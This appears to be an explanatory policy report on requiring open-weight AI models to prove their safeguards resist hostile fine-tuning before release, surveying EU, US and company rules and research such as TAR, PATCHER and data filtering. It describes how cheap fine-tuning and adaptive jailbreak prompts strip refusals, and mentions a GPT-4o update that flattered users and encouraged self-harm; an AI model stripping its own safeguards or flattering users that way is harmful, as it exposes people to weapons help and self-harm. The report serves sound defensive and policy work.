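# Requiring Proof of Tamper Resistance Before AI Model Weights Are Released

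## What would a tamper-resistance requirement ask of a developer?

A tamper-resistance requirement would allow a developer to publish an AI model's weights only after showing that the model's safeguards survive a specified amount of hostile retraining. Some researchers and policy groups favour such a rule. As of December 2026, the closest existing measures are developers' own release policies and recommendations from institutes.

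### What a download contains

A language model puts text through a long series of calculations, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how each calculation comes out. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the output is good, so they contain whatever the model has learned. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). At two bytes each, a common storage format, they take up about two terabytes.

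A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.

The alternative to releasing weights is to host the model. The weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can use filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and staff can check who the customers are, search the logs for abuse and close accounts. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so they don't apply when someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems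 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as trivial for the user to disable.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek accounted for this gap in the release policy it published on 3 December 2026. The policy requires separate approvals for hosted service and open weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model meant for open release must go through DeepSeek's risk tests without the service-side filters.

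A week earlier, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) had measured how much the filters contribute. When testers attacked one DeepSeek model with prompts that they kept adapting to get past its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Outer guardrails improved its resistance by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no say in the findings. The testers worked through an interface and did not touch the weights, so the scores without guardrails roughly describe the model as a downloader would first receive it, before any retraining.

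A host can also withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. Halting downloads can still slow the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but existing copies keep working. Because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never undo the release, any proof of safety has to come first and has to hold against methods that nobody has yet invented.

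### Hidden abilities and missing knowledge

Once the outer defences are gone, protection has to come from the weights. In this debate, a "safeguard" is anything built into the weights to prevent harmful use. Safeguards differ greatly in what they leave in the weights for an attacker to find.

A model learns chemistry, biology and programming from its training data. Later training that teaches it to refuse certain requests hides this knowledge but doesn't remove it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from OpenAI's own testing. The version of gpt-oss-120b with its safety training intact scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. After the researchers retrained a copy to comply and to do well at biology, that copy beat the human experts' baseline on the same questions.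 Some of the improvement came from the extra biology training, but the score of zero plainly didn't measure what the original model could do.

If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data (data filtering), the model never learns it, so an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. Tse and colleagues write that a capability that was never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on filtered data withstood far more retraining than models with defences added afterwards, but could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. Developers also try unlearning, which is training that aims to remove knowledge a model already has. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning has tended to obscure the knowledge rather than remove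 it, so in practice an "unlearned" model may be closer to one that refuses to share the knowledge than to one that never learned it.

Tampering is any change that someone makes to a released model's weights or internal activity to remove a safeguard. The usual method is fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new data. This can train a model to stop refusing requests. Nearly all the commercial appeal of open weights also depends on fine-tuning. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own paperwork, or a small company can adapt one to a language that the original developer neglected.

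The UK AI Security Institute wrote in August 2025 that dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes were enough to undo the defences that developers add after the main training. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier work, is that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, so a little more training removes it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakens refusals, so people can undo these defences by accident.

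Most users will never try to remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many lack the skill or incentive, and focuses its concern on highly motivated attackers. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else, as Tse and colleagues describe. Size gives the largest models some protection, because running and retraining them takes substantial hardware and expertise.

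Hosted models are also vulnerable, because some companies let customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack through OpenAI's own service that compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The paper concludes that limiting downloads does not fix the deeper vulnerability. This is right about fine-tuning, but it is weaker as an argument that hosted and downloadable models carry equal risk, because a host can still monitor what customers do with a retrained model and revoke their access, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out.

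### A rule with four blanks

Put as a single sentence, the requirement looks like this:

*A developer may publish the weights of [which models] only if [which safeguard] survives [which fine-tuning budget] without [what counts as failure].*

Much of the disagreement is about how to fill the brackets.

A rule covering every downloadable model would apply to student projects and tiny models that run on a phone. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models whose risky capabilities approach or match those of current frontier models, and most versions of the requirement would need a similar cutoff.

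The rule has to specify which safeguard must resist tampering. It should name a behaviour or a gap in knowledge in a particular field, such as refusing to help with biological weapons or lacking certain knowledge of virology, because a general claim that the model is safe is too vague to test. A filter shipped alongside the weights could hardly count, because a user can easily leave it out.

A rule would have to set a **fine-tuning budget**, the amount of tampering that the safeguard must survive, and could state it in training steps, data, computation, money or skill. The budget has to be finite because, according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make the work onerous. Plausible budgets differ by a factor of at least five million. The attack on OpenAI's service cost under $0.20, while Wallace and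 colleagues imagined an adversary with a seven-figure dollar sum to spend on computing. The rule would also have to settle what the attacker controls. The threat model in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, gives the attacker full control over the data, the training objective, the settings and the number of updates.

A tamper-resistance requirement would have to define failure, including how far the refusal rate for harmful requests must fall, whether from 99 per cent to 80 or to 5. Removing a model's refusals can also damage its general capability, and a model that complies with every request but produces gibberish is of little use to an attacker. *A Few Steps Further* counts an attack as successful only if the model both complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. A sensible definition of failure would also measure both.

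The finished rule might look like this, with invented values. When a model matches human experts on a virology test, its developer may publish the weights only if the model's refusals to help with biological weapons survive 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once. The model fails if a tampered copy answers more than 10% of requests for such help while keeping 90% of its general ability.

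The developer would first run the virology test to see whether the rule covers the model. Testers would then make copies and try to strip the refusals from each, varying the data and training settings but staying within the 2,000-step limit. They would test every copy on the harmful requests and check its general ability. If any copy fails, the release is blocked. If none fails, the developer has shown that these particular attacks did not work, but other attacks within the limit still might.

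### The durability test and the worst-case test

The procedure just described is a durability test, which measures whether the safeguard survives tampering. Developers who publish weights have more often reported a worst-case fine-tuning test, which measures capability. Before release, the evaluator removes the safeguard by fine-tuning the model for harm, then measures how dangerous the resulting model is.

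A model can fail the durability test badly and still pass the worst-case test. Suppose that a small model called Wren refuses 97 of 100 requests for help with biological weapons. Evaluators fine-tune a copy within the budget, and the copy refuses only 4, so Wren fails the durability test. The evaluators then train the copy further on biology and give it 100 hard multiple-choice questions, each with four options. It gets 29 right, which is close to the 25 or so expected from guessing and well below the 60 that the evaluators had set as the danger line. Its advice on practical laboratory problems is also muddled. Wren passes the worst-case test because it has little dangerous capability even without its refusals.

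Inkling is a close real-world counterpart to Wren, though far more capable. Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of it to comply with harmful requests and concluded that refusals cannot serve as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. The company published the weights anyway, because the compliant variants gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models already offered. Because that judgement is relative, it would allow the release of a dangerous model as long as equally dangerous ones were already available to download.

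OpenAI applied both kinds of standard to gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it for biology and for cyberattack, and it still performed below OpenAI's closed model o3 overall. The company's threshold for concern is a level it calls "High", which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level in either field. A strict tamper-resistance requirement that covered this model and its refusals would have blocked the release.

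Some writers confuse tamper resistance with capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI as having assessed the "tamper resistance" of gpt-oss, but then gives scores for knowledge of biology, which are evidence about capability. The relevant finding on resistance was the near-zero refusal rate, which suggested that the model was not resistant to tampering.

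The confusion matters for policy because a good result on one test cannot replace the other. The durability of a model's refusals matters little for severe risks if the stripped model is harmless, but it matters a great deal if the stripped model is dangerous, and Tse and colleagues accordingly tie the risk remaining after release to whether safety training survives further training. It would make sense to run the worst-case test first and require durability only of models that fail it. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research needs, warns that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

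A model can also pass a durability test and still be dangerous. The tester's attack budget may have been too small, or the safeguard may cover biology while the danger lies in cyberattack. The safeguard in a model trained on filtered data is its lack of dangerous knowledge, so a durability test has to measure that knowledge, much as a capability test would. But O'Brien and colleagues found that such models can use dangerous information once someone supplies it. Such a model could therefore pass a test of what it has retained but might fail if the tester also gave it a search tool.

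## Who has proposed such a requirement, and what do existing rules say?

None of the main proposals fills in all four blanks, and none specifies a fine-tuning budget. Several would keep a model's weights private until someone had shown that the risks were under control, but they don't specify what evidence would be enough. Official texts are hardly more exact. A voluntary European code calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning but doesn't specify how much fine-tuning, and a Californian bill that came close to setting a figure never became law.

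### Proposals to make release conditional

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, comes closest in principle to proposing this requirement. Its 2025 report *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel), reissued as a paper in February 2026, argued that developers should open models "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated".

This puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes closed weights the default for models that might be dangerous. It is broader than a demand for tamper resistance, though. Refusals that survived heavy retraining would be credible evidence, but so might a worst-case test showing that the model is harmless even with its safeguards removed. The Centre for Future Generations also wants release decisions tied to "concrete, testable safety criteria", but leaves most of the writing of those criteria to AI safety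 institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

The think tank admits that proof may be hard to produce. It describes unlearning and training methods meant to resist tampering as "early-stage and technically demanding". It also accepts that some future models may be too capable to release openly in any safe form, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Models already released could remain available, since many would count as low-risk under a credible standard.

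Anthony Barrett proposed a similar condition to the US government in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on open weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's resulting report, quotes his answer in a footnote. Barrett said developers should first offer a model through controlled access, wait to see whether substantial harms emerge, and publish the weights only after reaching "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management". The waiting period would show how people misuse a model while the host's filters and account checks are running. It would show much less about what they could do after retraining their own copy, so a developer could complete it without learning anything about tamper resistance.

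*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer for the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes a different kind of requirement. The leading American labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models and distillation, which means training a smaller model to copy a larger one. In exchange, Gupta and colleagues would have the labs publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, "once those models pass independent risk evaluations".

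Under this proposal, an outside evaluator decides whether the model passes, which is more than *Beyond the Binary* specifies. But the proposal aims to get more American weights published, because developers who want a downloadable model increasingly start with a Chinese one. The condition would apply only to labs that claimed the antitrust protection. The proposal also leaves open what the evaluators should test. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading labs don't release even their older models' weights, partly because they fear distillation. If the evaluators adopted a durability test that no model could pass, those labs might keep the legal protection and publish nothing, unless the protection depended on actual releases.

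Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something broader and looser in July 2026. At the time, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies had signed a letter supporting open weights. Some critics had accused Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and argued that one would not stop misuse because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

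He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to "go through mandatory safety testing" for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that the testing would have to be global and include China to work.

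Anthropic's proposal would apply to the most developers of any of these, but it is the furthest from a tamper-resistance requirement. Amodei does not set a passing score or specify what should happen to a model that fails. He argues that testing should determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. Either a durability test or a plain capability test would fit that description. The same tests might also lead to different decisions for open and closed models, since Amodei accepts that open weights may carry a higher risk. DeepSeek's release policy, which includes tests of unfiltered models, is more concrete on this point than any of the outside proposals.

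### The European code

The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that the models' capabilities make possible. The final version of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), dated 10 July, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

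Measure 5.1 requires signatories to adopt safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. (Jailbreaking means getting past a model's refusals with crafted prompts.) Under Measure 4.2, a company may put a model on the market only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Together, the two measures are the closest thing in any official text to a tamper-resistance requirement.

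The code is fairly clear about which models are covered. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act uses a training threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations as a marker of such models. The people who chaired the code's drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not take a model out of this group.

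The code requires every signatory to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It does not prescribe a safeguard against any of them. A signatory can, for example, filter training data, train the model to refuse, monitor its use, or hold back the weights at first.

The wording is vague about the fine-tuning budget, because "sufficiently robust" has no number attached. An appendix gives a method for setting one, at least for tests that measure what a model can do. Signatories write scenarios describing how someone might cause harm with the model, and their testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in those scenarios at drawing out its abilities, by fine-tuning if necessary. Testers must do much better if the scenario features a well-funded laboratory than if it features a graduate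 student with a rented computer. A company that imagines weak attackers therefore gives itself an easier test, although the AI Office receives its report and can question the choice.

Each signatory also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as measurable tiers of capability. It must leave a safety margin for, among other things, the chance that people will circumvent or deactivate the safeguards.

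How much testing a safeguard needs depends on how much the developer's safety case relies on it. Suppose one developer argues that its model has too little knowledge of biology to help anyone build a weapon, even without refusals. The tests that matter are then capability tests on a fine-tuned copy. A second developer concedes that its model could help but relies on refusals to prevent this, so the EU AI Office's code calls for testing those refusals against state-of-the-art fine-tuning attacks. If the second developer planned to publish the weights, it would have great difficulty passing, because fine-tuning easily undoes ordinary refusals. On a strict reading, the code already rules out the open release of a dangerous model protected only by refusals, though the developer is the first to apply the rule and uses criteria it wrote itself.

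Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators as well, unless they can't find qualified ones or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. To meet that standard, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. Thinking Machines also based its case for releasing Inkling on a comparison, but the code sets conditions that the reference model itself must meet.

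The code does specify an attacker's resources, but only for attempts to steal unreleased weights. Signatories must plan for outsiders equivalent to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The duty to guard the weights ends when the company publishes them, and only a general standard of robustness applies after that. The drafters could have described a hostile fine-tuner in the same terms, by specifying the number of people, the time and the money available.

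The code's remedies suit hosted models better than models with public weights. If a model's risks become unacceptable, a signatory may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but these measures no longer work once the weights are public.

In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard outside the EU for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services covered both open and closed models, but focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Britain had no rules aimed at open-weight models.

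### American reports, guidelines and bills

In its July 2024 report, NTIA set out three broad options for the federal government: restrict open weights, monitor them, or accept and even promote them. The restrictions it considered included outright bans, export controls and mandatory staged release, but none depended on whether a model's safeguards could survive fine-tuning. The agency recommended monitoring and advised against immediate restrictions.

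Some of the objections in NTIA's report to restricting model weights would also apply to a tamper-resistance rule. A rule limited to very large models would miss harms that small ones already cause. People were making sexual abuse images of children with image models well under the agency's cutoff of 10 billion parameters. Models from other countries would remain available whatever the United States did. Some commenters also argued that publishing weights is protected speech under the First Amendment, which could expose any rule requiring prior approval to a court challenge.

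That same summer, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which came closer to setting a numerical requirement than any rule in force today. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. This duty would have extended to derivatives of the models, including copies that other people had fine-tuned.

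Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy of its model unless someone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. In that case, the result counted as a new model, and the person who had made it took over the legal duties. Supporters presented the dollar figure as protection for start-ups that build on open models, since a small company could adapt one without taking on the duties of a large developer.

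In effect, however, the line would have required a developer thinking of publishing weights to consider what outsiders could do to the model with up to $10 million of retraining. That is more than the adversary imagined by Wallace and colleagues could spend. The limit on computation was similarly high. An outsider could have altered a model using up to three times the training computation that the EU treats as a marker of systemic risk in a new model, and the original developer would still have been answerable for the result.

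SB 1047 still fell short of a tamper-resistance requirement. The legal test was reasonable care, so a developer whose model stopped refusing harmful requests after cheap fine-tuning could have defended its release by showing that the model was not dangerous even without those refusals. The $10 million threshold divided responsibility between companies and did not require evaluators to spend that much on an attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

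The US standards agency, NIST, has drafted voluntary guidelines called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. The second draft, from January 2025, includes tamper resistance in a table of possible precautions, suggesting training methods that "make it more difficult for subsequent fine-tuning to remove safeguards". Developers can follow the guidelines without adopting this suggestion.

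The draft is more useful on testing. It recommends that developers have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. It advises them to hire a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and to consider every level of access a real attacker might have, up to direct access to the model's code and parameters. If the red team has less time, money or expertise than the likely attackers, the developer should compensate by making its task easier, for instance by dividing a hard job into parts. NIST also suggests a margin of safety to allow for what attackers may learn after release. All of these points would belong in a serious durability test, but the draft doesn't specify how large the red team's budget or the margin should be. If a developer can't manage the risk adequately, the draft advises it to decide whether to modify or delay the deployment. NIST, like Thinking Machines with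 Inkling, measures risk by what a model adds to the tools attackers already have.

Congress may go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks between Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Their draft would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

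As of 14 September 2026, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would hold and who would run the safety tests. The draft would apply to the most advanced models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models, and all three keep their strongest models' weights private. Nothing in Stan's account is specific to open weights or fine-tuning. Still, a power to block releases would add a penalty for failing, which the voluntary texts lack, and an agency with that power could demand proof of tamper resistance. State audit laws and the White House accord of September 2026 put more weight on safety procedures and outside audits.

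### An index that counts tamper resistance

Outside government, the Future of Life Institute already grades AI companies on whether their safeguards can survive retraining. The non-profit, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading developers twice a year. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, including "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning".

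That indicator is one of nine in a group called Current Harms, which also covers watermarking, privacy and military use. Seven reviewers grade the group as a whole and weight each indicator as they like, so the grades don't show how any company did on that one. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-; and Meta and DeepSeek each got a D-. xAI and the French company Mistral failed.

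The evidence sheet for the previous edition, from winter 2025, covered eight companies, all of which except Anthropic had published the weights of at least one model. The Future of Life Institute entered "No tamper-resistant safeguards" beside every one of those releases. They included Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's R1, which were frontier models for those companies, as well as older or smaller models such as xAI's Grok 1 and Google's Gemma.

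A company could therefore do well on this indicator by keeping its models closed. The sheet also had no way to credit a developer for checking how dangerous its model became after tampering. OpenAI's gpt-oss models received the same entry as Grok 1, although OpenAI had run a worst-case test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it.

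## How do tamper-resistant safeguards work, and what have they been shown to survive?

The entries in that index describe what companies have released. Researchers have built safeguards that, at least in their own tests, withstand much more tampering than ordinary refusals do. Some of these methods train a finished model against simulated attacks. Others change pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The developer can leave dangerous material out of that text, or confine what the model learns from that material to parts of the network that the developer can later delete.

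All of the evidence comes from small models. The largest one these teams defended has 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Inkling.

### Why unlearning comes undone

In unlearning, the developer collects texts on the dangerous subject, called the forget set, and texts on other subjects, called the retain set. The developer then trains the model further to make it worse on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady.

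Researchers often use Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a 2024 method, as the standard of comparison. It works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes RMU as a method that pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a random vector and tries to leave those for other text unchanged.

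In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model. They tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge closely related to weapons work that doesn't ask for hazardous information itself. The model appeared to have lost most of its biosecurity knowledge, as its score fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, its score averaged 64.9%.

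So most of the knowledge was still easy to recover. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that the finished network isn't organised in a way that lets anyone remove knowledge of just one subject.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. Training begins with a model that already has some ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. In each round, the developer attacks a copy of the model, checks how much of the dangerous ability came back, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less.

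1. In the inner loop, the developer copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. In the outer loop, the developer measures how far the copy has recovered the dangerous knowledge and calculates a change to the original weights that should make the attack less successful.
3. The developer also checks the original on harmless text and calculates a second change, to preserve its ordinary ability.
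4. The original receives both changes, and the next round starts from there.

For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds. In simplified notation, the training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ: a · E[ R(attack(θ)) ] + b · K(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and R is a penalty that grows as the attacked copy recovers. E averages this penalty over the attacks in the training set. K, which protects ordinary ability, is the model's error in predicting harmless text plus the squared distance between its current activations on that text and its activations before TAR began. The constants a and b set the balance, and for biosecurity they were 4 and 1.

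The choice of R mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained this way produced huge errors for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. They instead rewarded the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually blocked the simulated attack at all 64 steps.

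They then attacked the result with up to 26 fine-tuning set-ups per subject, usually for 500 steps. The set-ups differed in their data, their learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and whether they changed all the weights or only a small added set. Some of these attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly, and the "after" figures are averages over the attacks.

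| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| RMU, before attack | 31.2 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| RMU, after attack | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| General knowledge, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

On average, TAR held up far better than unlearning, with a mean biosecurity score of 35.2% after attack. But the results varied widely, and an attacker can choose the method that works best. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model scoring 30% or below, while the most successful reached 68%, almost the score of the undefended model. A rule that blocks release if any tampered copy fails would probably have blocked this model.

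TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates that differed from those in its simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that they could fix particular weaknesses by training against them, but this helps only against attacks that somebody has thought of.

The defence also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average. A version of TAR meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests was less effective. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. This version also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

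In their preprint, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps", and reported 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The version published at a conference in 2025 weakens the claim to "hundreds" of steps and assumes attackers take at most 500. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing these defences, cites an observation that developers often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers have found that the defences withstand several hundred at best.

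A real attack can run for far more than 64 steps, but simulating a longer attack in every round quickly takes too much computation. PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reuses each simulated attack instead. It runs one 300-step attack and records how much each weight changed. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the model to answer safely both with its current weights and with the recorded changes added to them. Then it simulates a new attack, and repeats the cycle 15 times. The full process took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

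The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems, then measured how often the model gave a harmful answer to prompts from a standard set. The rate was 18.2% for PATCHER and 56.0% for ordinary safety training. It was 91.2% for TAR, though that figure comes from a competing team's implementation on a much smaller model than the original work used.

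The result depends heavily on the attacker's data. The harmful examples in that test were different from those PATCHER had used in its simulations, but they came from the same collection. The rate of harmful answers rose to 37.1% with examples from a second collection and to 71.4% with examples from a third, hardly better than the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. A real attacker has no reason to use data that resembles the developer's, so 71.4% may be the more useful figure for a regulator.

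### Leaving the knowledge out

To test data filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the full collection of text for some models and filtered versions for others.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each training document against a list of technical terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then judged the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the word list, about 8.4% of those in the main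 stage of training.

The filtered models scored at about chance on biothreat questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, changing all the weights in some runs and only a small added set in others. The filtered models substantially resisted these attacks, for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining.

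When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles, the filtered ones gained no knowledge of biothreats. The same training quickly broke the defence in the comparison models, which relied on circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations when it processes harmful text.

O'Brien and colleagues cautioned that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They suspected that an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data on the dangerous subject.

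To measure how well filtered models use dangerous information in a prompt, the team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues noted that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use that tool too, so the model may add little. This argument is more reassuring about looking up facts than about a model that can combine and explain what it reads.

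Filtering does not work for every kind of safeguard. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers can filter out precise scientific facts because relatively few documents contain them, whereas insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that removing entire scientific fields seems to work better than removing niche topics, and that one attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. They also say nobody knows how well filtering would separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Filtering would therefore do little to help developers meet a requirement that named refusals as the safeguard.

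Filtering whole documents can discard a lot of harmless text, because a long article may contain only two dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also preserved more knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

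The factor of 7,000 measures the model's lack of knowledge at release and is weak evidence of how long that lack would last. Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times more robust than RMU against fine-tuning attacks, a much smaller advantage. They also found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a developer can filter and then add refusals.

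### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines. A company could train one model with virology and another without, but pretraining a large model twice is extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both from a single run. Most of the team work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

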